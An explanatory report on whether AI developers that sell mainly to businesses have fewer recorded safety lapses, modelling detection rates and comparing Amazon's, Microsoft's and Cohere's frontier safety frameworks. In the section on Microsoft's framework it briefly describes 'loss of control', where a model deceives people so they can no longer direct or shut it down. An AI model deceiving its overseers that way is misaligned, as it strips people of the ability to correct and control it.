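# Why AI Developers That Sell to Businesses Have Few Recorded Safety Lapses

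## The companies, the promises and the competing explanations

OpenAI, Google and xAI build large AI models and run public chatbots. Cohere, Amazon and Microsoft also build models, but they sell AI mainly to organisations such as banks, software firms and government departments. An enterprise-focused developer is a company that builds AI models and earns most of its AI revenue from businesses and governments, even if it also has consumer products.

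Since 2023, governments have asked both groups for promises about safety, and journalists, researchers and campaigners have recorded cases in which a company seemed to break one. Enterprise-focused developers seem to appear in those records less often than OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) or xAI. They may be more careful. They may also have promised less, or made their promises in contracts that outsiders cannot read. Their mistakes may also happen where few people are looking, and outsiders cannot tell unreported failures from an absence of failures.

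### How Cohere, Amazon and Microsoft sell AI

Cohere fits the label best. The Toronto company builds Command, a family of large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to read and write it), and narrower models for search, translation, speech recognition and document processing. It also sells a workplace assistant, North. Cohere (2026) describes itself as a provider of "sovereign AI for regulated industries and governments", where "sovereign" means roughly that the customer, or the customer's country, keeps control of the system. The company has no app for the public. The Logic reported that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has presented this as a strength because business customers pay the computing costs of running the models.

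Cohere is small and growing fast. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, put its annual recurring revenue at $240 million in 2025. Cohere says its recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to September 2026 and its customer count rose twentyfold to 300, according to *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026). Its customers include Bell Canada, Fujitsu, PwC and the banks RBC and TD. In October 2026 Cohere closed the first part of a funding round of up to C$7 billion, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, with the Government of Canada as one of the investors. The money is meant to help it build frontier models, the most capable of their day, according to Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE*.

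Cohere also signed an agreement on 16 September 2026 to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German company that develops small language models for businesses and government agencies. The two had announced the plan in April (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). At the signing, Cohere said the deal still needed regulators' approval. The merged company would keep the Cohere name, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin.

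How a customer reaches a model matters here as much as who the customer is, because it determines who can see a failure. Cohere's *Deployment Options* lists four routes. A customer can use Cohere's own platform, where the model runs on machines that Cohere manages and the customer's software sends requests and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). It can also go through a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, which hosts Cohere's models on its own machines. In the other two, the customer installs the software privately, either in a closed-off part of a rented cloud or on its own computers, which it may cut off from outside networks.

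Cohere tells buyers in *Private deployments* that prompts and outputs stay with them and that "we have zero access to the data you process". Sacra estimates that private installations bring in about 85% of Cohere's revenue. If that estimate is right, most of the revenue comes from installations where neither reporters nor Cohere can see the model's answers unless the customer shares them.

Amazon is much larger than Cohere. It sells AI chiefly through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which had sales of $45.98 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Amazon (2026) gives the annual rate as $184 billion. At that rate, AWS takes in about as much every half day as Cohere did in all of 2025. However, the AWS total includes ordinary storage and computing, so it does not measure AI sales alone.

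Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, offers models from Amazon and other developers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects most customers to use several models (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). Amazon's earlier Nova models were closed, so customers could use them but could not get a copy (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*). On 1 December 2026, Amazon launched Ergo, an open-weights model for software engineering and for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps (Amazon, 2026). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without going through Amazon. Customers can use Ergo on Bedrock or with Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, or download it and run it on their own hardware (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight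 AI Opportunity*).

Microsoft also rents out models through its cloud, Azure, but it sells a lot of AI inside software that offices already use. Its Copilot assistants work within Word, Excel and Teams, and GitHub Copilot helps programmers write code. People who use AI this way may never learn which model produced the answer. Microsoft builds its own models, including a family of small models called Phi, but it has long relied on models from OpenAI, in which it is a major investor.

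Neither Amazon nor Microsoft is purely an enterprise company. Microsoft offers a Copilot chatbot to the public, and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa is in millions of homes. Both companies also resell other developers' models. Microsoft's *How to deploy Cohere Embed models with Azure Machine Learning studio* is a guide to running Cohere's models on Azure. If a bank uses a Cohere model through Azure and the model fails, a report of the failure might name the bank, Microsoft or Cohere. Anthropic is also hard to classify. People know it for its chatbot, Claude, and its public statements on safety, but it earns much of its revenue from businesses, and Amazon is one of its investors.

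### What counts as a safety lapse

A safety lapse is a developer's failure to keep a safety promise, or a safety failure in a released system that the developer's stated practices should have prevented. It becomes a recorded lapse when it is public and a journalist, researcher, watchdog, regulator or the developer has written it down. The detection rate is the share of actual lapses that become recorded lapses. Nobody can measure that rate directly, because that would require a list of the unrecorded lapses.

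The definition has two halves because a broken promise and harm can each occur without the other. A developer that promises to publish safety test results with every major model, then releases one without them, has broken its promise even if the model never hurts anyone. When a model writes working malware for a stranger, the product has failed, and the failure counts as a lapse if the developer had said that it tests for such requests and blocks them. If the developer had never described any such safeguard, the damage is the same, but critics have no statement from the developer to hold it to.

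A developer can therefore keep a clean record by promising little. If it promises only to "consider" outside testing, it can consider it, decide against it and still keep its word. Microsoft promised little about reliability in its guide to the Cohere models. It described the feature as a preview, offered no service-level agreement (a guarantee about how well a service will run) and advised customers against using it for production work, so an outage would not have broken any promise. A company can hedge a statement about safety in the same way.

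Who receives the promise also matters. A public commitment is a safety promise to governments or the public, and anyone may check whether the developer keeps it. A contractual assurance is a promise to a customer in a contract. Normally only the two parties can enforce it, and often only they can read it, so a breach may end in a refund or a private settlement without becoming a recorded lapse.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

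The Biden White House collected the first major set of public commitments in 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July of that year. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out the eight promises, which in short are to:

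- test models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, using both staff and outsiders who try to make the system misbehave ("red-teaming");
- share information about risks with governments and other companies;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft, including theft by insiders;
- reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways to mark or trace AI-generated sound and images;
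- report publicly on what models can do, where they fail and how they fared in safety tests;
- do research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
- put AI to work on large problems such as climate change and cancer detection, and support education about AI.

The companies said they would keep these promises until regulation on the same issues took effect. The scope of the promises is less clear than the list suggests. The July text applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" and gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and Amazon's Titan as examples of that frontier. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

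The difference matters a lot for a company that trails the leaders. Ergo is far stronger than GPT-4, yet it scored 65.4 out of 100 on one set of Amazon's internal software tasks, against 85.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The July text covers Ergo if "current" means July 2023, but if it means the day of release, Amazon could release a powerful model without having any obligations under the text.

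The White House created no mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies also did not promise to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting. A signatory that has disclosed nothing about how it guards its weights may guard them well or badly, and it has not broken a promise just by staying silent.

The second set is easier to check. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how it will test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Twelve had done so by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. This count comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*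 (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two signatories were partial cases. IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks in a framework, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Mistral and IBM both sell heavily to businesses, so having business customers evidently does not guarantee that a company will deliver even a document it has promised.

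Cohere, Amazon and Microsoft signed both sets of commitments and published their frameworks. xAI, which has had a lot of bad press, signed only the Seoul set. The number of pledges signed does not explain the difference between the two groups of developers.

### Why the record might be short

The fewer-risks explanation is that enterprise-focused developers have fewer recorded lapses because they do fewer risky things or do them more carefully. This is somewhat plausible. A bank's assistant serves adults who log in under their own names and answer to an employer, so it is unlikely to become a lonely teenager's confidant. A large customer can also insist on tests before it signs. But Amazon has just released a strong model that it cannot take back from those who download it, and Cohere now wants to build at the frontier, so any lower risk they had in 2024 may not last. The best evidence would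 come from running identical tests on both groups' models and comparing which products each company chooses to release. The explanation would gain support if enterprise-focused developers' models resisted misuse more reliably in those tests. Low complaint numbers would not support it, because they also depend on how many people are watching.

The fewer-promises explanation is that these developers have made fewer or vaguer public commitments that could be broken. All three signed in Washington and Seoul, so the explanation depends on what they wrote afterwards. The frameworks do differ. METR observes that Cohere's emphasises harms in particular fields, such as malware and discriminatory outputs, rather than catastrophic risk alone. A researcher could test the explanation by comparing the documents clause by clause, counting the promises that an outsider could check, and then counting how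 often each company broke one. If the gap between the groups shrank when broken promises were counted per checkable promise instead of per company, vague wording would account for part of it. If the enterprise-focused developers' documents were as specific and strict as OpenAI's, the explanation would fail.

Under the less-scrutiny explanation, enterprise-focused developers have lapses as often as other developers, but theirs are found or reported less often. A reporter can open ChatGPT and try to make it misbehave, but cannot log in to an assistant inside a Canadian bank. If that assistant fails, the bank may keep quiet out of concern for its reputation and its regulators. Business customers employ security teams and lawyers, and may well notice faults that an ordinary user would miss, but faults they settle privately never enter the public record. Evidence for this explanation would have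 to come from sources that do not depend on press interest, such as compulsory disclosures, court files or security research. If lapses at enterprise-focused developers appeared there about as often as lapses at other developers, weak scrutiny would be the likelier reason for their short record. Microsoft also allows a comparison within one company, between the Copilot that anyone can use and the services that only business customers see.

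All three explanations can be partly true, and the same fact may support more than one. A private installation limits who can use a model, which may reduce harm, but it also hides any harm that remains. Sacra attributes 85% of Cohere's revenue to such installations, which fits equally well with Cohere being careful and with its lapses going unobserved. Testing the same model outside a customer's installation would help distinguish these explanations, because the result would not depend on customers reporting problems.

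## What a short record can prove: a model, and studies of other industries

Each of the three explanations is about a different number. The fewer-promises explanation concerns the number of checkable promises, the fewer-risks explanation the share of them that a company breaks, and the less-scrutiny explanation the detection rate. Multiplied together, they give the number of recorded lapses to expect:

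expected recorded lapses = checkable promises × share broken × detection rate

A "checkable promise" here includes any stated safety practice specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company followed it. The formula also assumes that a company breaks each promise at most once, which is crude but keeps the arithmetic simple.

### Three imaginary firms

Suppose Firm A has made 40 checkable promises and breaks 10% of them, and outsiders catch half of these lapses. It has four lapses, two of which go on record. Firm B has made 10 promises and breaks 20% of them, but outsiders catch 10% of its lapses. Firm C has also made 10 promises and breaks 4% of them, and outsiders catch half of its lapses.

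| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable promises | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Share broken | 10% | 20% | 4% |
| Expected actual lapses | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Expected recorded lapses | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a clean record | 14% | 82% | 82% |

The last row assumes that recorded lapses follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. If the expected number of events is λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ). For Firms B and C that is e^(−0.2), or about 82%.

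Firm B breaks its promises five times as often as Firm C, but both are equally likely to have a clean record. Someone who thought the two firms equally likely to be careless before looking at their records should still think so afterwards. Waiting longer would not help, because both firms' counts of recorded lapses would grow at the same rate.

A clean record is about six times as likely for Firm B or C as for Firm A, so it helps to tell either of them from A. It suggests that the product of the three numbers is small, but it doesn't show which of them is responsible. Firm A is more reliable than Firm B, breaking half as large a share of its promises, but it can expect ten times as many recorded lapses because it has made four times as many promises and outsiders are five times as likely to catch it when it breaks one. At B's detection rate, a firm could break all ten of its promises and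 still have a 37% chance of a clean record.

In practice, recorded lapses probably come in clumps, because a reporter who finds one tends to look for more. For the same average number of lapses, clumping makes clean records more common, so a clean record rules out even less than the table suggests.

A change in scrutiny would help tell B from C. If outsiders caught every breach at both firms, B's chance of a clean record would fall to 14%, while C's would still be 67%. Economists who study tax evasion and fraud look for such changes or differences in scrutiny.

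### How economists separate misconduct from detection

The economist Jonathan Feinstein set out a general method in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990). It uses one equation for the probability, p, that a person or company breaks a rule, based on characteristics such as income or size, and another for the probability, d, that an inspector catches a violation, based on facts about the inspection. A file shows a violation with probability p × d and is clean with probability 1 − (p × d). Clean files therefore include both those who complied and violators the inspector missed. The researcher then finds the pair of equations that best fits all the files.

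This works only if something changes d without changing p. If all inspectors and all companies were alike, a 2% rate of detected violations could mean that 20% of companies offend and inspectors catch a tenth of them, or that 4% offend and inspectors catch half. This is the same problem as with Firms B and C.

Suppose a tax office assigns returns at random to two examiners, and one finds evasion in 30% of them while the other finds it in 15%. The returns are alike on average, so the second examiner catches half as much evasion as the first. The true evasion rate is 30% if the first examiner misses nothing, and higher otherwise. The data give the ratio between the examiners, but to estimate the overall rate, the researcher has to assume something about the better examiner or about the mathematical form of the equations.

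Research on American tax returns has used such differences between examiners. Feinstein's *Publications* also lists a paper on safety violations and inspections at American nuclear power plants, a subject closer to AI safety than tax is.

In *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, Wang, Winton and Yu (2010) studied companies going public. They used a type of model with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one for whether a company commits fraud and one for whether the fraud would be detected, because the data show only fraud that was both committed and detected. They found that companies become more prone to fraud as investors grow more optimistic about an industry, but less prone when the optimism is extreme. Two of the reasons were how closely investors monitor companies and how much executives' pay depends on short-term results.

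In an earlier thesis, *Securities Fraud*, Wang (2005) pointed out that a count of detected cases can mislead because the same characteristic may make fraud less common and detection more likely, or the reverse, and the two effects can offset each other. For example, an AI developer that hires more safety testers may break fewer promises but also discover and publish more of its own breaches, so its count of recorded lapses might not change.

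Researchers cannot yet fit such a model to AI developers using companies as the unit. These models need many companies, including those with clean records, and only twenty signed the Seoul commitments. Researchers could get a larger sample by counting model releases or products instead, but releases from one company share the same staff and rules, so they are not independent cases.

A harder problem to fix is that nothing changes detection alone. Nobody assigns inspectors to AI developers at random, and most things that make a developer easier to watch also change what can go wrong. For example, launching a public chatbot probably raises both p and d, because vulnerable users and reporters can both use it. Comparing Microsoft's public Copilot with its business services holds the company constant but has the same problem.

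### What the fall of Arthur Andersen exposed

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States until its client Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in late 2001 and brought Andersen down too. About a fifth of large American public companies used Andersen that year and had to find another auditor. *How pervasive is corporate fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) treats this as a natural experiment. New auditors, journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) suddenly had reason to examine Andersen's former clients. The clients had not expected this scrutiny, so it could not have affected how much fraud they had already committed.

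The study compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. It counts frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If both groups committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients, then the normal detection rate is the rate at which fraud surfaced at the other companies divided by the rate at the former clients.

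Auditors brought to light 21 of the frauds in the study. Its published ratio implies that 7 were among former Andersen clients (2.0% of them) and 14 were among the other companies (0.6%). Dividing the second rate by the first gives a detection rate of 0.29. The same calculation gives 0.34 for corrections to published accounts, 0.47 for shareholder lawsuits over securities fraud and 0.52 for enforcement cases by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. The best estimate, which combines the auditor and correction figures, is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. This means that for every fraud on record, there were probably about two that nobody had found.

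Some evidence supports the assumption that Andersen's clients were no worse than others. None of eight measures covering 1998 to 2000 showed the former clients to be significantly more prone to fraud, and from 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, fraud came to light at similar rates in both groups. The assumption that scrutiny exposed everything is surely too strong, but if some fraud stayed hidden, the true detection rate is even lower than the estimate. A bigger weakness is the small number of cases behind some of the figures. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), put the detected share at one quarter. The cases are also allegations that ended in settlements, so no court established that the executives intended to deceive anyone.

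Borrowing the one-third figure for AI would be a mistake. Securities fraud has a legal definition, auditors have access to the books, and specialist lawyers look for misstatements whenever a large company's share price drops. None of this exists for AI safety promises, which suggests a lower detection rate, but reporters cover OpenAI far more closely than the average electricity company, which suggests a higher one.

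Even if a detection rate of one third were right for AI, it could not by itself explain why some developers have shorter records than others. If outsiders caught a third of lapses at every developer, the company with the most recorded lapses would usually also have the most actual lapses. Less scrutiny can explain a shorter record only if detection rates differ between companies.

Dyck and colleagues estimate that the detection rate for shareholder lawsuits is 0.29 for companies with less than $750 million in assets and 0.47 for large companies. They think the rate is lower for small companies because lawyers have less to gain from suing them. The estimates from account corrections and SEC cases were no lower for small companies, so the difference seems to come from the lawyers' incentives rather than from company size itself.

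Political influence may matter as well. Yu and Yu (2011), in *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection*, found that fraud at companies that lobby went undetected for an average of 117 days longer than fraud at other companies, and that regulators were 38% less likely to be the ones who detected it. The sample contains only large frauds that somebody eventually caught. Amazon and Microsoft lobby, but so do OpenAI and Google, so lobbying is unlikely to explain much of the gap between the two groups of developers.

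It also matters who detects misconduct. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported fraud cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in detecting the fraud, which did not depend mainly on investors, auditors or the SEC. People were more likely to speak up if they had access to information or could earn money by doing so. The prospect of a better reputation was a weak incentive, except for journalists working on large cases.

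If AI is similar, employees might expose a lapse at Cohere about as readily as one at OpenAI, because both companies have staff who know what happened. But journalists have much less to gain from a story about Cohere, and business customers have their own reasons to keep quiet. This gives some reason to expect a lower detection rate for a little-known developer that sells only to businesses, though nobody has measured it.

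The Andersen study's method may be more useful for AI than its results. To apply it, a researcher would need an event that exposed several developers to much closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Examples would be a leak of contracts from a law firm that several of them used, or a new law that forced only some of them to disclose incidents.

### Which clothing companies campaigners chose

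In the 1990s, American campaigners accused clothing and shoe companies of profiting from sweatshops. Poor conditions were common across the industry, but campaigners pressured only some companies. Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014) summarises research by the sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child into why. They found that campaigners tended to target companies that were large, had prominent brands or had good reputations, and that a company with all three traits was almost certain to be targeted.

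Bartley and Child followed 151 large American companies from 1993 to 2000. They used 1,467 articles on labour issues from two trade journals, along with some other sources, to record which companies campaigners targeted each year. About 27% of the companies became targets at least once, most of them in more than one year. After allowing for size, companies known for their advertising or branding had more than twice the odds of becoming a target. Companies that business people admired had nearly two and a half times the odds. Public attention was also clustered, since a company that had been a target before was more likely to become one again.

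Tultex, a sportswear maker, shows how a company could escape notice. A Mexican factory that sewed its shirts had wages and hours much like those at a nearby factory that made jeans for Liz Claiborne. Campaigners criticised Liz Claiborne over its suppliers in Central America but left Tultex alone. Tultex had its own brands but spent little promoting them, and the business world did not think highly of it.

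The choice of source also made a big difference. Bartley and Child searched the *New York Times* and eight other newspapers and found only a quarter of the companies that campaigners had targeted in 1994, and half of those targeted in 1996. Anyone relying on the general press would have thought that many of these companies had no critics. Records of AI lapses that draw mainly on news reports could have a similar gap.

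In this study, selling to the public did not appear to attract scrutiny by itself. General retailers deal directly with shoppers, but they were unlikely targets once the researchers allowed for size. The companies most at risk were those that design and advertise products but own no factories, such as Nike. Part of their extra risk disappeared when the researchers took branding and reputation into account, so a company's prominence seems to have mattered more than whether it dealt with shoppers directly.

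This makes the less-scrutiny explanation more plausible for Cohere than for Amazon or Microsoft. Few people outside the industry have heard of Cohere, whereas Amazon and Microsoft are among the best-known companies in the world, and the clothing evidence suggests they should attract plenty of critics. But a company's fame may not extend to all its products. Far more people know Amazon's shop than Bedrock, and a reporter looking for a story about AI may not think of either. The clothing study measured the fame of whole companies, so it cannot show whether a famous company's lesser-known products receive less scrutiny.

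The comparison between business and consumer sellers is also incomplete, because all of the companies in the sample owned brands. The factories that worked for them sold only to other businesses, and many of the abuses happened there, but campaigners directed their anger at the brands. An AI developer that supplies a bank may benefit in the same way, if customers and reporters blame only the bank. This would lower the detection rate for the developer even if the failure made the news.

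The study also offers little support for one version of the fewer-promises explanation, in which companies attract critics by presenting themselves as virtuous. Companies that had charitable foundations, or were listed in an index of socially responsible investments, were not significantly more likely to become targets after the researchers controlled for other factors. But these are general signs of good citizenship, and critics can much more easily hold a company to a specific promise, such as one to publish a test report.

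These findings may reflect more than scrutiny, as Bartley himself has suggested. He told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he suspects the companies that relied most on branding were "more ruthless than the others" with their suppliers. If so, campaigners may have targeted some companies partly because they behaved worse. The study measured pressure from campaigners but not conditions in each company's factories, so it cannot separate misconduct from detection the way Feinstein's method tries to. The same doubt applies to AI, because the most famous developers may also take the most risks.

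### Promises without penalties in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry offers a test of whether companies that make voluntary promises behave better. Its main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after disasters such as the gas leak at Bhopal in India had damaged the industry's reputation. Members accepted ten principles and six codes covering over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have programmes for reducing pollution, but did not specify how much to reduce it. Members assessed their own progress and did not have to undergo outside checks. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

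The Seoul commitments have a similar design, since each developer largely decides for itself what its framework will require.

King and Lenox studied emissions from 1987 to 1996 at 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which larger plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

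Larger and better-known companies were more likely to belong to the programme, as were companies that polluted more than their peers. After joining, members did not clean up faster than non-members. In the simpler analyses they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. That stricter test relied on little data, because only companies that joined or left during the period could be used to estimate the effect. The safest reading is that there was no sign of a benefit.

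Later studies are mixed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They found that plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants owned by non-members. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different statistical method gave a much smaller effect, about 0.7 accidents per 100 plants. Perhaps companies put more effort into preventing accidents than into reducing pollution because accidents are sudden, expensive and hard to hide, though neither study tested that idea.

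The membership results may be the most useful part for AI. Polluting companies joined Responsible Care more readily than clean ones, so a signature did not show that a company was careful. Cohere, Amazon and Microsoft deserve little credit for signing in Washington and Seoul until somebody checks what they did next. Famous companies were also keener to join. If famous AI developers make more promises and outsiders watch them more closely, two of the three numbers in the formula rise together, and the gap between their records and those of obscure developers can become very large even if they all behave the same way.

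The analogy has limits. Researchers can add up emissions in pounds and compare plants. No similar unit exists for AI safety, where a lapse may be a late report, a stolen file or a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The law also required chemical companies to report their emissions, whether or not they joined the programme. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

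Most chemical makers sell chiefly to other businesses, and the public rarely sees inside their plants. Researchers could still compare them because the law required them all to report the same figures. King and Lenox suggest that voluntary programmes may need penalties from "informed outsiders", such as regulators or independent certifiers, who can find out what a company is doing and have no stake in protecting it. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments require anyone to certify that an AI developer has kept its word.

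## What the companies promise in public

No one is required to certify that an AI developer kept its commitments, so outsiders check by comparing what the company wrote with what it did. How much they can check depends on how the commitments are worded. The most detailed public commitments from Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere are the frontier safety frameworks they published after the Seoul summit. Amazon's and Microsoft's are built much like OpenAI's, around thresholds for dangerous abilities, while Cohere's takes a different approach.

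### Amazon's three thresholds

Amazon's framework covers three risks and sets one "critical capability threshold" for each. A model reaches the weapons threshold if it would let a non-expert reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It reaches the cyberattack threshold if it would let someone with an undergraduate's grasp of hacking find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. It reaches the AI research threshold if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks.

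Before releasing a model, Amazon tests it for the most dangerous capabilities. It uses standard benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. If the model reaches a threshold, the testers report to the senior vice-president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders must approve the safeguards, review a further test of whether they work, and decide whether to launch. If the safeguards fail, Amazon says it will not deploy the model until it has better ones. It doesn't promise to stop developing the model in the meantime. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, but not in Amazon's.

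Amazon also promises to publish information about its safety evaluation when it launches a frontier model, and to review the framework at least once a year. It has published at least one such evaluation, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, by Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues.

This promise matters more for Ergo, the open-weights model that Amazon launched in December 2026. Several of the framework's safeguards filter prompts and answers while the model runs, or keep outsiders away from the weights. Amazon cannot enforce either kind on a downloaded copy. The framework still allows an open release if the model stays below the thresholds, so the safety case for Ergo depends heavily on the tests Amazon ran before launch. Amazon calls Ergo a "frontier" model in its announcement, which makes it hard to argue that the promise to publish does not apply.

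### Microsoft's February 2026 revision

Microsoft's original framework covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, meaning a model's ability to do expert-level work alone, including AI research. The current version, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from February 2026 and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control. Under the framework, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for example because it deceives them.

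Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with tests of general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If a model does well enough, Microsoft tests it for dangerous abilities and rates each risk as low, medium, high or critical. For example, the weapons risk is high if the model gives meaningful help to someone with a science education who wants to build a known weapon, or to an expert who wants to build a new one. The autonomy risk is high if the model can do several days' worth of general work alone, and critical if it can fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Amazon's only threshold for AI research is close to Microsoft's critical level, so a model could trigger extra safeguards at Microsoft well before it would at Amazon.

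Microsoft may release a model with low or medium risk ratings under its ordinary rules. If a rating is high or critical, the company must add protections and test again until the rating comes down. It promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough. The executives in charge of AI governance, or people they choose, make the final decision and must also be satisfied that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft says it will publish each model's capabilities, limitations, relevant evaluations and risk rating, but it may withhold details that are dangerous or commercially sensitive.

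Microsoft has not set thresholds for the two new risks. It says it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept. Loss of control is on the list, but without a threshold, nobody can show that Microsoft released a model that exceeded the acceptable risk.

Some of the other changes make the framework less demanding. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), Microsoft promised to repeat its tests for dangerous abilities at least every six months. It now promises to repeat them only after a material change in the model's risks, although the general screening continues every six months. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to the framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. It also dropped a sentence about automatically monitoring models' written reasoning. The change log lists the new timetables but not this deletion, which presumably falls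 under "other edits".

Microsoft also changed which models it screens. In 2025 it screened any model it was optimising for frontier performance or had trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It now screens models that fall under the frontier rules of laws such as the EU AI Act, and models it substantially retrains. This may cover more models, since the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Critics can also now argue from a legal definition instead of Microsoft's own view of which models are at the frontier.

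Both frameworks leave out much of what the two companies sell. Microsoft's is mainly for its own frontier models, so it does not cover an OpenAI model that Microsoft puts into Copilot without substantial retraining. Amazon's covers only models that Amazon develops, which excludes other developers' models on Bedrock. A Microsoft or Amazon product can therefore fail badly without breaching either framework. Microsoft also has a separate, wider governance programme for all the AI it deploys.

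### Why Cohere left out nuclear weapons and autonomy

Cohere (2025) divides risks into malicious use, such as someone asking for malware or child sexual abuse material, and harm from ordinary use, such as biased or insecure output. It estimates how likely and severe each harm would be in a business. Cohere considers discrimination both likely and severe when a model summarises CVs for a hiring manager. It rates malware as severe but unlikely, because employers usually control how staff may use company systems. It says the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot.

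Cohere mentions that other developers set thresholds for risks such as radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication, and explains why it does not. It argues that research on whether models will develop such abilities and cause real harm is immature, is not transparent enough and often lacks a clear account of how the harm would happen. It objects that studies of biological weapons look at access to information but ignore the other steps an attacker would need to take, and that they do not systematically compare models with the internet. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

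The criticism of the research was fair for at least some studies in early 2025, but it doesn't justify leaving the risks out. If nobody has properly compared a model with the internet, a developer can do so itself, as Amazon's uplift studies are designed to do. Cohere's approach also means it would start to manage a severe risk only after someone else had measured it.

Cohere has what it calls a "bright line" in place of thresholds for dangerous abilities. It considers a model safe to launch if tests show "no significant regressions" compared with its earlier models. When a test finds a regression, Cohere says it investigates and fixes the problem before release. The chief executive has delegated the final decision to the chief scientist.

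This rule would catch a new model that was more biased than the last one, provided Cohere tests for that bias. But a model as unsafe as the last one would pass. A new model might also be much better at writing malware without doing worse on any of Cohere's tests. Cohere doesn't say how large a regression has to be to count as significant.

Cohere says it publishes its models' capabilities, limitations and evaluation results, including scores on tests such as BOLD, which measures bias in generated text. Its website still offers Version 1.0 of the framework, from February 2025. By comparison, METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. Frequent revision isn't necessarily good, because a company can weaken its promises each time, but Cohere wrote its framework before it raised money to build frontier models.

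### The case that Cohere and Amazon make

In September 2026 the leading AI companies argued publicly about whether to slow down. According to *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* (李, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported the call. The chief executives of Nvidia and Meta said that each company should assess and control its own risks.

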